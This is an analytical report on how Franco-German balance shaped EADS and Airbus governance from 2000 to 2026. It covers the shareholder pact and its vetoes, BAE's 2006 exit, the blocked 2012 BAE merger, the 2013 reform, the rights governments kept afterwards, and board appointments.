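EADS could make very large decisions even though its board was split into national camps. It launched the A380 in its first year. In 2001 its board met six times and authorised the creation of Airbus as a single company, a new European missile company and work on the A400M military transport. The board made these decisions without much visible trouble, probably because each brought work to both countries. It had far more difficulty when one country had to lose something, such as a top post or a plant.

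Dual leadership also weakened oversight, a second problem that is easier to overlook. Because joint decisions could start national quarrels, EADS left as many decisions as possible to the divisions, and the chief executives had little control over Airbus, the largest of them. This kept the peace for several years, but it also meant that nobody above Airbus was in the habit of checking its work when it got into trouble. Dual leadership probably did more harm this way than through open deadlock.

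The case for the system rests on how EADS began. According to senators Le Grand and Ries, DaimlerChrysler made strict equality of power a condition of joining and opposed giving the French state a right to intervene. It could have gone back to BAE Systems and left the French out. The senators concluded that EADS would probably not exist if the French government had refused. FlightGlobal also wrote that the balance of nationalities had helped persuade politicians and the public in both countries to accept the merger.

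This is good evidence that the merger required equality, but weaker evidence that it required two people in every post. The founders could have appointed a German chairman and a French chief executive in 2000 and agreed to swap later, as they did in 2007. But the side that waited for the more powerful post would have had to trust the other to give it up after five years, and in 2000 the two sides had only just stopped seeking mergers with or against each other. Appointing two people to each post required much less trust, and it gave jobs to both companies' chief executives, who expected them.

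Both readings can therefore be largely right. The founders probably needed some visible guarantee of equality, and two chief executives were the simplest one available. Their mistake was keeping the arrangement too long. Le Grand and Ries note that the founders had described it as provisional from the start, but EADS's published rules set no date for ending it. When the first contracts ran out in 2005, the leading advocate of a single chief executive was also the candidate for the job, so the Germans could not treat the proposal as neutral. The owners did not try again until the A380 crisis forced them to.

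### What the 2007 reform left in place

Gallois took over as sole chief executive in August 2007 and said he did not want to be "the French CEO of EADS", according to DW's *Overcoming Quarrels*. He now had clear authority over the company's daily operations, including those of Airbus. EADS had removed the duplicate posts, but its owners still divided the remaining ones by nationality. The head of Airbus also continued to report to a chief executive from the other country, first Enders to Gallois and then Brégier to Enders.

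Each side kept a veto over the decisions it cared about most. The directors from both Sogeade and DaimlerChrysler still had to approve the appointment of the chairman and of the chief executives of EADS and Airbus, and major strategic decisions and investments. A majority of the board could overrule one country only on ordinary business.

The owners carried out the rotation as planned. In January 2012 the board named Enders and Lagardère to their new posts, which they took up at the end of May. CAPA's *EADS Board of Directors announces future top management appointments and Board composition* (2012) describes the change as an application of the succession process that EADS had updated in October 2007. The agreement held even though Grube, one of the people who made it, had left and another German, Bodo Uebber, had become chairman.

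The reform also left the contract between the owners in force. Sarkozy and Merkel postponed decisions on new investors and on shareholders' voting rights, and they disagreed about how to raise money for new aircraft. DaimlerChrysler and Lagardère both wanted to sell their shares eventually. Keeping the two countries equal would then require finding other owners.

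## State shareholdings and the power to block a merger

Every large sale of EADS shares by DaimlerChrysler or Lagardère had to preserve the balance between France and Germany. Eventually, only the German state could take over DaimlerChrysler's role. In October 2012 the German government stopped a merger between EADS and BAE Systems. Eight weeks later, the governments agreed to give up the formal vetoes in the owners' 2000 contracts.

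### How the shareholder pact worked

EADS's *Reference Document, Financial Year 2000* (2001) gives the ownership in April 2001:

| Owner | Share of EADS | Place in the pact |
|---|---|---|
| DaimlerChrysler | 30.29% | Pooled its votes |
| Sogeade (French state and Lagardère group) | 30.29% | Pooled its votes |
| SEPI (Spanish state) | 5.53% | Pooled its votes |
| DaimlerChrysler, separate holding | 2.75% | Voted the same way as the pool |
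| French state, separate holding | 0.34% | Voted the same way as the pool |
| Other investors and employees | 30.80% | None |

The French state held its half of Sogeade through another company, Sogepa. Lagardère held 37 per cent of Sogeade, and the bank BNP Paribas and the insurer AXA held the other 13 per cent, which they had agreed to transfer to Lagardère in 2003. This gave the state about 15 per cent of EADS, and it had promised DaimlerChrysler not to own more.

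Under the pact, DaimlerChrysler, Sogeade and SEPI pledged their shares to a Dutch company, EADS Participations, which alone could vote them. It cast about two-thirds of all votes at EADS's general meetings as one block. According to FlightGlobal, the founders chose the Netherlands as neutral territory, and the arrangement kept the complicated ownership in each country separate from EADS.

The French state also had a veto over large decisions, which it exercised through two other companies. Suppose EADS wanted to buy a business for €600 million:

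1. The board of Sogeade's managing company voted first. The state and Lagardère each nominated four of its eight directors, and an acquisition above €500 million needed six votes.
2. If the state's directors voted against the purchase and it fell short of six votes, Sogeade's four directors at EADS Participations had to oppose it as well.
3. The board of EADS Participations had nine members and also needed six votes. With four against, the proposal could get five at most.

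The veto also covered strategic alliances and some large share issues. But if the state caused a deadlock by using it, DaimlerChrysler could make Sogeade buy all its EADS shares at an average market price. EADS had issued shares to the public at €18 in July 2000. At that price, DaimlerChrysler's holding would have cost about €4.8 billion, and Lagardère could have left the state to pay all of it. Each time the state used its veto, it therefore risked losing its German partner and having to pay for the shares. The only exception was ballistic missiles, where the state could refuse a sale without giving DaimlerChrysler the right to be bought out.

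Spain had a much narrower veto. For the first three years it could block major changes to the industrial plan for CASA, its former national firm. SEPI said it intended to sell its EADS shares within those three years, but it still held 5.4 per cent at the end of 2012.

### Matched sales and the German investors

DaimlerChrysler and Lagardère could not sell their pooled shares before July 2003. After that, if one side wanted to sell, the pact allowed but did not oblige the other to buy the shares or sell the same proportion of its own. In practice, neither country wanted its side to hold the smaller stake, so a private owner that wanted to sell needed an owner on the other side to sell too.

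The first large matched sale came on 4 April 2006, about ten weeks before the A380 announcement that sent the share price down. DaimlerChrysler and Lagardère each arranged to sell 7.5 per cent of EADS, and Airbus records that both companies described the balance of control as unchanged. DaimlerChrysler agreed to sell about 61 million shares to a group of banks and raised about €2 billion. Lagardère instead issued bonds that it would repay in EADS shares, and it delivered those shares in three instalments between June 2007 and March 2009, according to EADS's *Registration Document 2012* (2013). The French side therefore owned more of EADS than the German side for more than two years, but this mattered little because the pact gave them equal power.

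When Lagardère's stake halved, the French state neither bought nor sold shares, so its stake in Sogeade rose from half to two-thirds. The matched sale kept the two countries equal but made the French side more state-owned.

Shares sold on the open market could also go to buyers whom neither government had chosen. By September 2006 the Russian state bank Vneshtorgbank had bought 5.04 per cent of EADS. The pact's defence against unwelcome shareholders applied only to a holding equal to at least 12.5 per cent of the pooled shares, or about 8 per cent of the company in 2001.

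DaimlerChrysler then wanted to reduce its stake again, from 22.5 per cent to 15. This time no French owner was selling, and AFP's *DaimlerChrysler Stake In EADS Must Remain German* raised the question of who would buy the shares. DW reported that the German government was reluctant to buy them and preferred a private solution.

The solution came in February 2007, when DaimlerChrysler put its whole 22.5 per cent stake in EADS into a new holding company and sold a third of that company to 15 investors for about €1.5 billion, according to its *Form 6-K* (2007), a filing with the American stock market regulator. The investors got the economic benefit of 7.5 per cent of EADS, but DaimlerChrysler kept all the votes. In compensation, it promised them 175 per cent of the normal EADS dividend.

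Seven private investors took 60 per cent of the group's stake and eight public ones took 40 per cent. The largest public investor was KfW, the German government's development bank, with 13 per cent, and the state of Hamburg took 10 per cent. The private investors included three foreign banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse, which together put up a quarter of the money. The investors did not all have to be German, because a German company would cast the votes.

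The investor group, later called Dedalus, was meant to be temporary. A source quoted in DW's *EADS Deal Reached* called the arrangement "no more than a loan". DaimlerChrysler, by then renamed Daimler, could dissolve the group from July 2010, but in March that year the company and the investors met at the chancellery in Berlin and agreed to keep it going.

| Date | German side | French side |
|---|---|---|
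| April 2001 | DaimlerChrysler 30.3% | State 15.1%, Lagardère and its financial partners 15.1% |
| March 2007 | DaimlerChrysler 15%, investor group 7.5% | State 15%, Lagardère 15% (half of it already committed for sale) |
| March 2009 | Daimler 15%, investor group 7.5% | State 15%, Lagardère 7.5% |

Around EADS's tenth anniversary, its chairman, Bodo Uebber of Daimler, defended the effort put into this balance, telling FlightGlobal: "With an imbalance, we would not have succeeded." He was talking about the founding of EADS, and the evidence supports him on that. By 2010, however, the balance depended on Daimler, which no longer wanted the shares, and on investors whom Daimler had to pay extra to hold them.

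### How BAE Systems left Airbus

BAE Systems could leave more easily because it owned 20 per cent of Airbus, the subsidiary, and was not part of the balance inside EADS. But Airbus was not listed, so BAE could not sell its shares on a stock exchange, and few outsiders would have wanted a minority stake in a company that EADS controlled. The two owners' July 2001 agreement therefore gave BAE a put option, the right to make EADS buy its whole stake, at a price set by an independent expert if necessary.

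BAE used the option in 2006:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | BAE announces that it is discussing a sale with EADS |
| 7 June | BAE formally exercises the option |
| 13 June | Airbus announces the second A380 delay |
| 20 June | BAE and EADS appoint the bank Rothschild as independent expert |
| 2 July | BAE announces Rothschild's price, €2.75 billion |
| 5 July | BAE announces an audit of Airbus |
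| 6 September | BAE's board recommends the sale to shareholders |
| October | EADS buys the stake |

BAE had expected much more. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reported an expected price of €3.5 billion to €4 billion. EADS had valued the stake at €3.5 billion in its accounts, and The Independent's *BAE orders full audit of Airbus* describes that figure as conservative. But FlightGlobal put Rothschild's price at the low end of EADS's earlier assessment, so EADS may have used a range.

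The price came to £1.90 billion at the exchange rate in BAE Systems' *Airbus valuation* (2006). By September the pound had risen, so the same sum was worth £1.87 billion. Part of it went back to Airbus, because BAE had borrowed about €1.2 billion of Airbus's cash.

*The Independent* reported that BAE's executives were furious that EADS had warned of the A380 delay less than a week after BAE exercised the option. Massy-Beresford wrote in *Flight International* that, in hindsight, it was hard to see how BAE's timing could have been worse. The complaint is understandable, because BAE had chosen to sell without knowing about a delay that greatly reduced the price. But it is not clear that EADS had hidden anything. The French regulator later found that in March, EADS executives knew of a delay to only one aircraft. If Rothschild had set its price before the news came out, EADS would have overpaid.

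BAE's shareholders could still have rejected the sale. Before they voted, BAE used its contractual right to audit Airbus, and the results persuaded its board to go ahead. BAE Systems (2006) said Airbus might need a lot of cash and BAE might have to wait a long time for a materially better price. On 3 October EADS announced a third A380 delay, longer than the second. Given what was known by then, €2.75 billion looks like a reasonable price for the stake, though a bad one compared with what BAE had expected in the spring.

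The put option guaranteed BAE a buyer and stopped EADS from setting the price alone, but it did not protect BAE from bad news that arrived after it had given notice. The option worked well for Airbus, because a partner with a fifth of the company left in six months while the British factories kept making wings. The 1969 agreement between France and Germany deliberately had no procedure for withdrawal, so a partner's departure would have started with an argument about what it owed.

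### The attempted merger with BAE in 2012

Six years later, BAE Systems and EADS tried to merge. They confirmed the talks on 12 September 2012, after BAE's share price had moved, in *Response to share price movement* (2012). Under the proposal, they would keep separate stock market listings but run the business as one group with identical boards. EADS shareholders would own 60 per cent of the group and BAE shareholders 40 per cent, according to CAPA's *EADS and BAE Systems confirm they are in discussions over business combination* (2012).

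EADS wanted a way into the American defence market, where BAE was already a major supplier. The companies planned to separate sensitive defence work from the rest of the merged group, particularly in the United States. They would also give the French, German and British governments a special share each, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE and EADS discuss possible merger*. Aviation Week's *BAE Systems and EADS terminate merger talks* reports that by October the companies had agreed on the commercial terms, management structure, strategy and dividend policy, but they still needed the governments to agree.

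The British government wanted France and Germany to limit their influence so that BAE could keep its close relationship with the Pentagon (RNZ, *BAE, EADS call off merger*, 2012). British politicians also disliked that France and Germany would have large holdings while Britain would have no direct stake, according to The Independent's *BAE abandons £28bn EADS merger plans after German opposition*.

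The American government was not a party to the talks, but BAE could do secret work for the Pentagon only under a special security agreement. According to *EADS and BAE Systems, a European mega-merger* (2012), the Americans insisted that France and Germany each hold no more than 9 per cent of the new group if BAE was to keep that agreement. The French state owned 15 per cent of EADS, whose shareholders would receive 60 per cent of the new group, so the state's stake would have shrunk to 9 per cent anyway. France would not have had to sell any shares to meet the limit, but it would have had to promise not to buy more, for example from Lagardère. It reportedly accepted a limit on the evening before the deadline.

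Germany's position was harder to satisfy. Its government held no direct stake, so it would have had to buy one to match France. Trade Arabia's *$45bn BAE-EADS merger talks collapse* (2012) lists the size of the state holdings and the location of the headquarters among the unresolved questions. Henrik Uterwedde of the German-French Institute told AFP that Germans feared a duopoly in which Toulouse ran civil aircraft and London ran defence (The Local).

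BAE and EADS ended their merger talks on 10 October, the deadline for either doing so or asking for more time. In a joint statement, quoted in Aero-Mag's *BAE Systems and EADS terminate merger talks* (2012), they blamed the governments' conflicting interests without naming any government. BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, said of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, "It was she who made the deal not go ahead" (The National's *Merkel to blame for BAE and EADS merger failure, says Olver*). A senior French official gave the same account (Jarry's *EADS/BAE Systems deal talks blocked by German government*). Tom Enders, the German chief executive of EADS, told employees that he had never expected such opposition, "in particular not in Berlin" (The Local's *EADS boss surprised by German reaction to talks* (2012)).

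Germany's defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, denied that his country was at fault. Most of the people who blamed Merkel had wanted the deal and had a reason to blame someone else for its failure. But sources in her own government also explained, in Fox Business' *"Major Tom" brought to earth as Merkel says 'Nein'*, why she had turned against it. They said that the business logic was doubtful, that more state involvement might damage sales, and that Germany, given its history, was uncomfortable helping to create the world's biggest arms manufacturer. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Merkel stopped the merger, though less clear which of her reasons mattered most.

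The Independent's *The failed EADS and BAE merger and how Merkel's wings were clipped* argues that Merkel cared about parity with France and not much about influence over the company. Parity was clearly important, but it cannot fully explain her position, because the American limit was the same for both countries and Germany could have bought a stake equal to France's. Fox Business reports that some people thought Berlin had been offered good terms, including a shareholding and guarantees on jobs and offices. Equal shares would not have settled where the company made its decisions, and Germany risked losing that role to France and Britain.

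Merkel blocked the merger although the German state held hardly any shares in EADS. KfW owned just under 1 per cent through the investor group, and Daimler controlled the votes on that stake. But the merger plan required Germany to accept a special share and a new role in the company, so Merkel could stop it by refusing.

### The agreement of December 2012

On 5 December 2012 EADS, its main shareholders and KfW agreed to end the pact. City A.M.'s *Shareholders clinch deal on EADS structure* reports that the deal reused many of the mechanisms drafted for the BAE merger, which helps explain how the parties reached it in eight weeks.

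France and Germany would each hold about 12 per cent of the votes and Spain about 4 per cent. Twelve per cent was more than the 9 per cent that the Americans would have allowed France and Germany in the merged company, but without BAE there was no Pentagon agreement to protect. Daimler and Lagardère would be free to sell their shares.

Germany reached its share in several steps. Daimler sold 7.44 per cent of EADS on the market on 6 December, and KfW bought 2.76 per cent as part of that sale. In January KfW bought out the private investors in Dedalus and those from the state of Baden-Württemberg, while the other four federal states stayed in. This gave the German public owners 10.2 per cent. EADS then planned to buy back and cancel up to 15 per cent of its shares. If it cancelled the full 15 per cent, the German holding would rise to 12 per cent, and the government could reach its target without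 buying any more shares.

France, by contrast, already owned more than its ceiling allowed, so it agreed to place the extra 3 per cent in a Dutch foundation without voting rights, according to DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012). Airbus reported that Spain was also above its ceiling and that a late amendment allowed it to sell shares in the days after the reform took effect.

Shareholders approved all 15 resolutions in Amsterdam on 27 March 2013 (EADS, 2013), and the reform took effect on 2 April. The table compares the new rules with the pact as it stood after the 2007 changes.

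| | Under the pact | From April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Daimler, Sogeade, the Spanish state and, briefly, KfW | The French, German and Spanish states |
| Combined votes | Just over 50% at the end of 2011 | Less than 30% |
| Board | 11 directors, four of them independent | 12 directors, at least eight of them independent |
| Who proposed directors | Mainly the founding shareholders | A committee of the board |
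| Veto over strategy and top appointments | Each side's directors | None |
| Limit on any shareholder | No general limit | 15%, with exemptions for the three states |

The 15 per cent limit applies to votes as well as shares. A shareholder who goes above it has two weeks to sell the excess. Otherwise the excess shares go to a foundation, which passes on the dividends but casts the votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders cast theirs. A bidder is exempt from the limit only if its public offer brings its holding to at least 80 per cent of EADS.

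The new board elected Denis Ranque, a Frenchman, as chairman and reappointed Enders, a German, as chief executive, so the two countries still split the top two posts. It also approved a budget of up to €3.75 billion for the share buy-back, according to EADS (2013). Lagardère soon sold its remaining 7.4 per cent stake for €2.28 billion, ending its involvement in defence, Business Recorder reported.

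Enders was delighted, and said in the company's announcement, EADS (2012), that the board and executive team would now decide strategy without interference from particular shareholders.

### Why the governments gave up their vetoes

Two months before the December agreement, Germany had blocked a merger that would have been the largest deal in the company's history. It did so by political means, which no contract between shareholders could take away. The formal veto, written into the pact's companies, belonged to the French state, which had been willing to let the merger happen. In the December agreement, France gave up that veto and Germany gained a shareholding it had never had.

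The pact was also ending for other reasons. According to KfW (2013), the negotiations began because Daimler and Lagardère wanted to leave completely. In November 2011, ten months before the BAE talks became public, Daimler had agreed in outline to sell shares to KfW. Under the terms EADS published in 2001, the partnership would dissolve if one side's holding fell too far behind the other's, and the French veto would lapse, except on missiles, if Lagardère's share of Sogeade fell below 20 per cent. If those terms still applied in 2012, the governments were giving up rights that would soon have expired.

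Rebuilding the pact with state money would have required both governments to buy more shares. To replace Daimler and its investors in full, Germany would have had to buy 22.5 per cent of EADS, more than twice the 10.2 per cent it settled for. France would have had to buy Lagardère's shares and break its promise to stay at or below 15 per cent.

Dutch law was another obstacle, because since 2007 shareholders acting together with 30 per cent or more of a company's votes have had to offer to buy all the other shares. The members of the pact were exempt because they had held their shares before the law changed. KfW joined under the old pact for a few months without making a bid, so the governments might have found a way to keep the exemption. Without it, an offer for the other half of EADS would have cost more than €12 billion, since the company's budget for buying back up to 15 per cent of its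 shares implies a total value of at least €25 billion. The three governments avoided this risk by keeping their combined votes at 28 per cent.

The governments also kept more blocking power than the announcement suggested. EADS said no shareholder would have a veto at general meetings, and no single shareholder has one by right. But the company needs 75 per cent of the votes cast to issue more than €500 million of new shares without first offering them to existing shareholders. A large merger paid for in new shares would probably need such a vote, and three governments with a combined 28 per cent could defeat it. France and Germany could also obstruct a hostile takeover by refusing to sell their combined 24 per cent, because the bidder could not then reach the 80 per cent it needs to be exempt from the ownership limit.

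France or Germany alone can block some changes to the company's articles of association, its basic rules. The three states agreed to vote against any change unless both countries supported it, so if either objects, their combined 28 per cent defeats any amendment that needs a 75 per cent majority. The governments had lost the right to decide what EADS bought or whom it hired, but France and Germany could each still protect most of the rules that kept anyone else from taking control. They also signed separate security agreements with EADS covering their most sensitive military work.

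## The rights and influence governments kept after 2013

At the end of 2025 France and Germany each owned about 10.8 per cent of Airbus, and Spain owned about 4.1 per cent. Other investors owned most of the rest, and Airbus itself held 0.64 per cent, which carries no votes, according to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026). Together the three governments held 25.7 per cent, slightly less than the 28 per cent they planned in 2012.

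The governments' remaining influence comes partly from contracts and the company's articles of association, and partly from custom. They no longer vote on strategy through a shareholder pact or nominate directors of their own.

### The security agreements

France and Germany would each keep their rights under their security agreements even if they sold all their shares.

The French agreement works through a subsidiary, the French Defence Holding Company, which holds the sensitive French assets. Airbus proposes outside directors for the subsidiary's board, and the French state can accept or reject them but cannot nominate its own. Airbus says two of these directors must also sit on its main board. The German agreement is similar, so four of the twelve seats on the main board go to people approved by one of the two governments.

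This gives the governments much less power than the pact did. A government can turn down someone it considers a security risk, but Airbus then proposes the next candidate.

France has further rights over Airbus's nuclear missile businesses. Airbus owns 37.5 per cent of MBDA, whose French company is the main contractor for France's air-launched nuclear missile, according to *Airbus Group*, by the campaign group Don't Bank on the Bomb. Airbus also owns half of ArianeGroup, which builds the M51 missile for French submarines. An agreement with Airbus lets the French state veto a sale of the ballistic-missile business, and buy the business if an outside shareholder acquires more than 15 per cent of Airbus. A similar agreement covers the air-launched missiles. Germany has no nuclear weapons and no equivalent right, so the two governments do not have equal power over this part of the company.

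### The limit on any one shareholder

Airbus enforces its 15 per cent ownership limit by suspending the rights of shareholders who exceed it. Under the *Proposed Articles of Association* (2015), drafted for Airbus' conversion to a European company, a shareholder loses its votes and dividends on the excess shares as soon as Airbus orders it to sell them. If it does not sell them within two weeks, it loses the votes and dividends on its entire holding until the excess shares pass to a foundation. The foundation must sell any shares it has held for more than six months.

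The limit also applies to shareholders acting together. Otherwise, three investors working together could each buy 10 per cent and jointly control the company. Dutch takeover law applies to groups that together control 30 per cent of the votes, but Airbus's articles lower the threshold to 15 per cent.

The three states are such a group. The Dutch financial regulator's register (AFM, *The French Government*) shows that in April 2013 France held 112 million shares but reported 244 million votes, presumably because it had to count its partners' votes too. The articles exempt the states from the 15 per cent limit because together they already held more than that when it took effect. A state that left the group would lose the exemption and have to keep its own holding below 15 per cent, as all three already do. Another government could join the group with the approval of Airbus's board, which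 may not refuse unreasonably.

While the states remain in the group, the caps in their 2012 agreement, not the articles, stop any one of them from going above 15 per cent. EADS announced at the time that each state would also have the first right to buy shares another wanted to sell, but the caps limit this right. If France sold its whole stake, Germany could buy only a little over 1 per cent of the company before reaching its own cap of about 12 per cent. The states would have to raise the cap or let most of the French shares go to other investors.

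### What the states can block

Every Airbus share carries one vote, and the large shareholders have no special voting rights, according to Airbus' *Annual General Meetings*. Whether the states can block a decision therefore depends on the majority it needs and on how many other shareholders vote.

- **75 per cent of votes cast:** changes to the most protected articles, including the 15 per cent ownership limit, the Dutch head office, the rules for nominating directors and the restriction on large share issues.
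- **Two-thirds:** other changes to the articles, dissolving the company, and appointing a director whom the board has not proposed.
- **Simple majority:** nearly everything else, including the accounts, appointing directors proposed by the board and dismissing directors. Statutory mergers also belong here if at least half the share capital is at the meeting, and otherwise need two-thirds.

A resolution that needs 75 per cent of the votes cast fails if more than a quarter are against it. France has 10.9 per cent of the votes, excluding shares held by the company itself, so it can defeat such a resolution alone only if turnout is below about 43 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for each required majority.

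| States voting against | Share of all votes | Can block a 75% resolution | Can block a two-thirds resolution | Can block a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 4.1% | Turnout below 17% | Turnout below 12% | Turnout below 8% |
| France or Germany | 10.9% | Turnout below 43% | Turnout below 33% | Turnout below 22% |
| France and Germany | 21.7% | Turnout below 87% | Turnout below 65% | Turnout below 43% |
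| All three | 25.9% | At any turnout | Turnout below 78% | Turnout below 52% |

France, Germany and Spain can always block changes to the most important articles of association if they vote together, but none of them can block much alone. If France or Germany objects to a change to the articles, all three must vote against it, so either country can in effect use their combined 25.9 per cent. EADS's 2012 announcement had described a more equal arrangement, in which any of the three could ask the others to vote against certain changes.

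Spain's small stake can determine whether the three governments are able to block a resolution that needs a two-thirds majority. If shareholders cast 70 per cent of the possible votes, France and Germany together have 31 per cent of the votes cast, just short of the third they need to block it. With Spain, they have 37 per cent.

If every shareholder voted, the states together would have barely enough votes to block the resolutions that need 75 per cent approval. If Airbus issued about 3.5 per cent more shares and the states bought none, their combined share would fall to 25 per cent, though they could still block in practice because some shareholders never vote. Share buy-backs have the opposite effect, and in April 2026 shareholders authorised the board to buy back up to 10 per cent of the company. If Airbus bought and cancelled that many shares, the French and German stakes would rise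 to 12 per cent each, the level of their cap, without either government spending anything.

The states have less power to force changes. France and Germany each own more than the 10 per cent needed to call a shareholders' meeting, and Spain owns more than the 3 per cent needed to put an item on the agenda. But at 70 per cent turnout, the three governments would need nearly half of the other votes cast to appoint a director against the board's wishes. They would need only about a fifth of those votes to dismiss a director, although the board would then propose the replacement.

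### The board and its nationality rules

The board makes most of the decisions that governments care about. It has at most twelve members, and the chief executive is the only one who also works for the company. All the others were independent at the end of 2025. A simple majority can decide where to put a major new factory or whether to move existing work, but some decisions need a larger majority. Airbus' *Powers* lists these as:

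- appointing or removing the chair and the chief executive
- moving the headquarters of Airbus or its main companies
- strategic alliances
- investments, acquisitions and sales above €800 million

The larger majority makes it harder for one country's supporters to push through a chief executive or move the headquarters. Factories, which France and Germany fought over for decades, have less protection.

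At least ten directors must attend or be represented for these decisions. If fewer do, a second meeting needs only eight. Four directors could therefore delay the choice of a chief executive by staying away, but could not prevent it that way.

The board's internal rules also require a majority of the directors, including the chair, to be EU nationals, and a majority of those to live in the EU. The chief executive must be an EU national and live in the EU. These rules keep control in Europe but do not divide it between France and Germany. Nine of the twelve directors on the board that shareholders elected in April 2026 were EU nationals: four Germans, three French, a Spaniard and a Dane. The other three were two Britons, one of them also American, and a Norwegian.

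Under a looser rule, according to Airbus, the people who select board candidates must also consider the balance of nationalities among the countries where the company has its main industrial centres. For management jobs, Airbus' *The Board of Directors* gives the principle as the "best person for the job", combined with a balanced team. EADS used almost the same phrase in 2007, when its owners had just divided the top posts by nationality. Directors could cite either rule to defend a choice made partly on nationality, though neither reserves a post for any country.

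### Who has held the top posts

Since the 2013 reform, the board has chosen the chair and chief executive without nominations from the states. For the first six years, its choices looked much like those made under the old system.

| Period | Chair | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 to April 2019 | Denis Ranque (French) | Tom Enders (German) |
| April 2019 to April 2020 | Denis Ranque (French) | Guillaume Faury (French) |
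| April 2020 to September 2026 | René Obermann (German) | Guillaume Faury (French) |
| From October 2026 | Amparo Moraleda (Spanish) | Guillaume Faury (French) |

Faury's appointment meant that the chair and chief executive were both French for a year, which would have been hard to imagine under the pact. The board chose Obermann, a German, as the next chair at about the time Faury took over, so Germany knew how long the imbalance would last. The 2019 and 2020 changes amounted to a slower version of the swap the owners arranged in 2007.

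Moraleda's appointment as chair departed further from this pattern. Economía Digital's *Amparo Moraleda, la mujer que rompe techos de cristal* (2026) describes it as a break with the tradition of a French or German chair. Her predecessor, Obermann, told the board he would not seek another term in 2027 and stepped down on 1 October 2026, according to Airbus' *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM* (2026).

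There were good reasons to appoint Moraleda apart from her nationality. She is a former executive of IBM and the Spanish energy company Iberdrola. She had been on the Airbus board since 2015, longer than any other member, and chaired the committee that recommends appointments. A Spanish chair may also have been easier for both large shareholders to accept than a French or German one, though this is a guess. The chair has no casting vote, so Moraleda cannot break a tie between French and German directors.

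Germany now holds neither of the two top posts. The French debate that autumn was nevertheless about Germans having too much power.

### The French debate over German managers

The complaint concerns the executives below Faury. Karaiosifidis (2026), in *Airbus*, an article for the Greek defence site Ptisi, describes a gradual shift towards Germany and lists four Germans in important jobs:

- Lars Wagner, head of commercial aircraft since January 2026 and formerly chief executive of the German engine maker MTU
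- Michael Schoellhorn, head of defence and space
- Thomas Toepfer, finance director
- Carmen-Maja Rex, head of human resources

A Frenchman, Matthieu Louvot, still runs the helicopter division. In Atlantico's *Airbus : Lars Wagner, l'Allemand qui pourrait succéder à Faury* (2026), the analyst Claire Martel argues that each appointment is legitimate on its own, but that together they shift the balance on which the company was built. The article cites a Reuters report that the board will decide on Faury's future in 2027, with Wagner as his likely successor.

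The shift is smaller than the list suggests. Germans have run the defence and space division since its creation in 2014, and the finance director was already German when the pact ended. Frenchmen have led the helicopter business since 2013. These posts seem to follow the traditional division of jobs. Wagner's predecessor at commercial aircraft, Christian Scherer, was also born in Germany. The clearest recent change is in human resources, the least powerful of the four posts, where Rex succeeded a Frenchman.

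Wagner's job matters more because commercial aircraft bring in about 70 per cent of Airbus's revenue. Airbus must also prepare a replacement for the A320, which Atlantico counts among the stakes in the succession. Designing and assembling the new aircraft could provide work for decades, so French politicians have reason to care who runs the division. But a German manager does not necessarily favour German factories. Even if Wagner did, the board would have to approve any major change in where Airbus does its work.

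The board is probably becoming more French. In October Airbus named two Frenchmen to it, Christophe Fouquet of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Florent Menegaux of the tyre company Michelin, according to *Airbus stellt Verwaltungsrat personell neu auf* (2026). ABC Bourse's *Airbus remanie son conseil d'administration avec les départs de René Obermann* (2026) reports that Jean-Pierre Clamadieu, a French director, will leave along with Obermann. If the two newcomers take their seats and there are no other changes, the board will have four French directors and three Germans, compared with three French and four Germans in April. The directors will choose Faury's successor, although the debate has concentrated on the managers.

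### How normal a company Airbus has become

If the states sold all their shares, the security agreements and France's rights over missiles would remain. The 15 per cent limit would remain too, but other shareholders could abolish it with a 75 per cent vote. The custom of balancing nationalities might also continue, because governments would still buy Airbus's military aircraft and lend money for its airliners. Germany held hardly any shares when it stopped the merger with BAE Systems in 2012.

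Airbus is therefore best described as a company in which governments hold narrow reserved rights. These rights help them stop a takeover or keep a missile business under owners they trust, but do not let them choose an aircraft or decide where Airbus builds it. In commercial decisions like these, Airbus behaves much more like a normal company. In 2025, for example, its board oversaw the purchase of factories from the American supplier Spirit AeroSystems and a preliminary agreement to combine its space business with those of Thales and the Italian firm Leonardo. Governments may well have had views on both deals, particularly the space agreement, but their shares gave them no veto.

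The evidence that custom still keeps France and Germany equal comes almost entirely from appointments, and it is weaker than it was. Under a strict custom, the board would not have let two Frenchmen hold the top posts for a year, or let Germany lose the chair without gaining the chief executive's job. But the pattern of the past thirteen years is too regular to be an accident. Directors probably treat nationality as one consideration among several, and give it more weight when a choice would leave either country underrepresented.

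The decision on Faury's future will test this. If Wagner succeeds him while Moraleda is chair, neither the chair nor the chief executive will be French for the first time since EADS began. The board could compensate by giving Wagner's present job to a French manager, as the owners did in 2012 when Enders became chief executive of EADS and Brégier replaced him as head of Airbus.

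## The failed Franco-German fighter project as a comparison

In June 2026 France and Germany gave up on building a fighter together after nine years. They had launched the project without setting up a common company to run it, so its failure offers some evidence of how much having one mattered to Airbus. The evidence is limited because fighter projects differ from airliner projects in other ways.

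### How the governments set it up

The fighter, called the New Generation Fighter, was the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched in July 2017. Spain joined in 2019. The three countries expected to spend about €100 billion on replacing the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. They also planned an engine, drones to fly alongside the fighter, and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking aircraft, drones and other forces.

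The governments gave each part of FCAS its own lead firm and division of work, according to *FCAS*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Dassault Aviation, the family-controlled French company that makes the Rafale, led work on the fighter. Airbus's defence division represented both Germany and Spain. The French state owned as much of Airbus as the German state did, but on the fighter Airbus was in effect the German side.

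France and Germany had also agreed to develop a tank together, and German politicians accepted compromises on the fighter to keep the tank project moving because they thought their tank makers needed it. Toulouse and Hamburg had settled their quarrel over Airbus assembly lines with a similar exchange. But by 2026 the German tank industry was growing faster than it had in decades, so Germany had less reason to compromise on the fighter.

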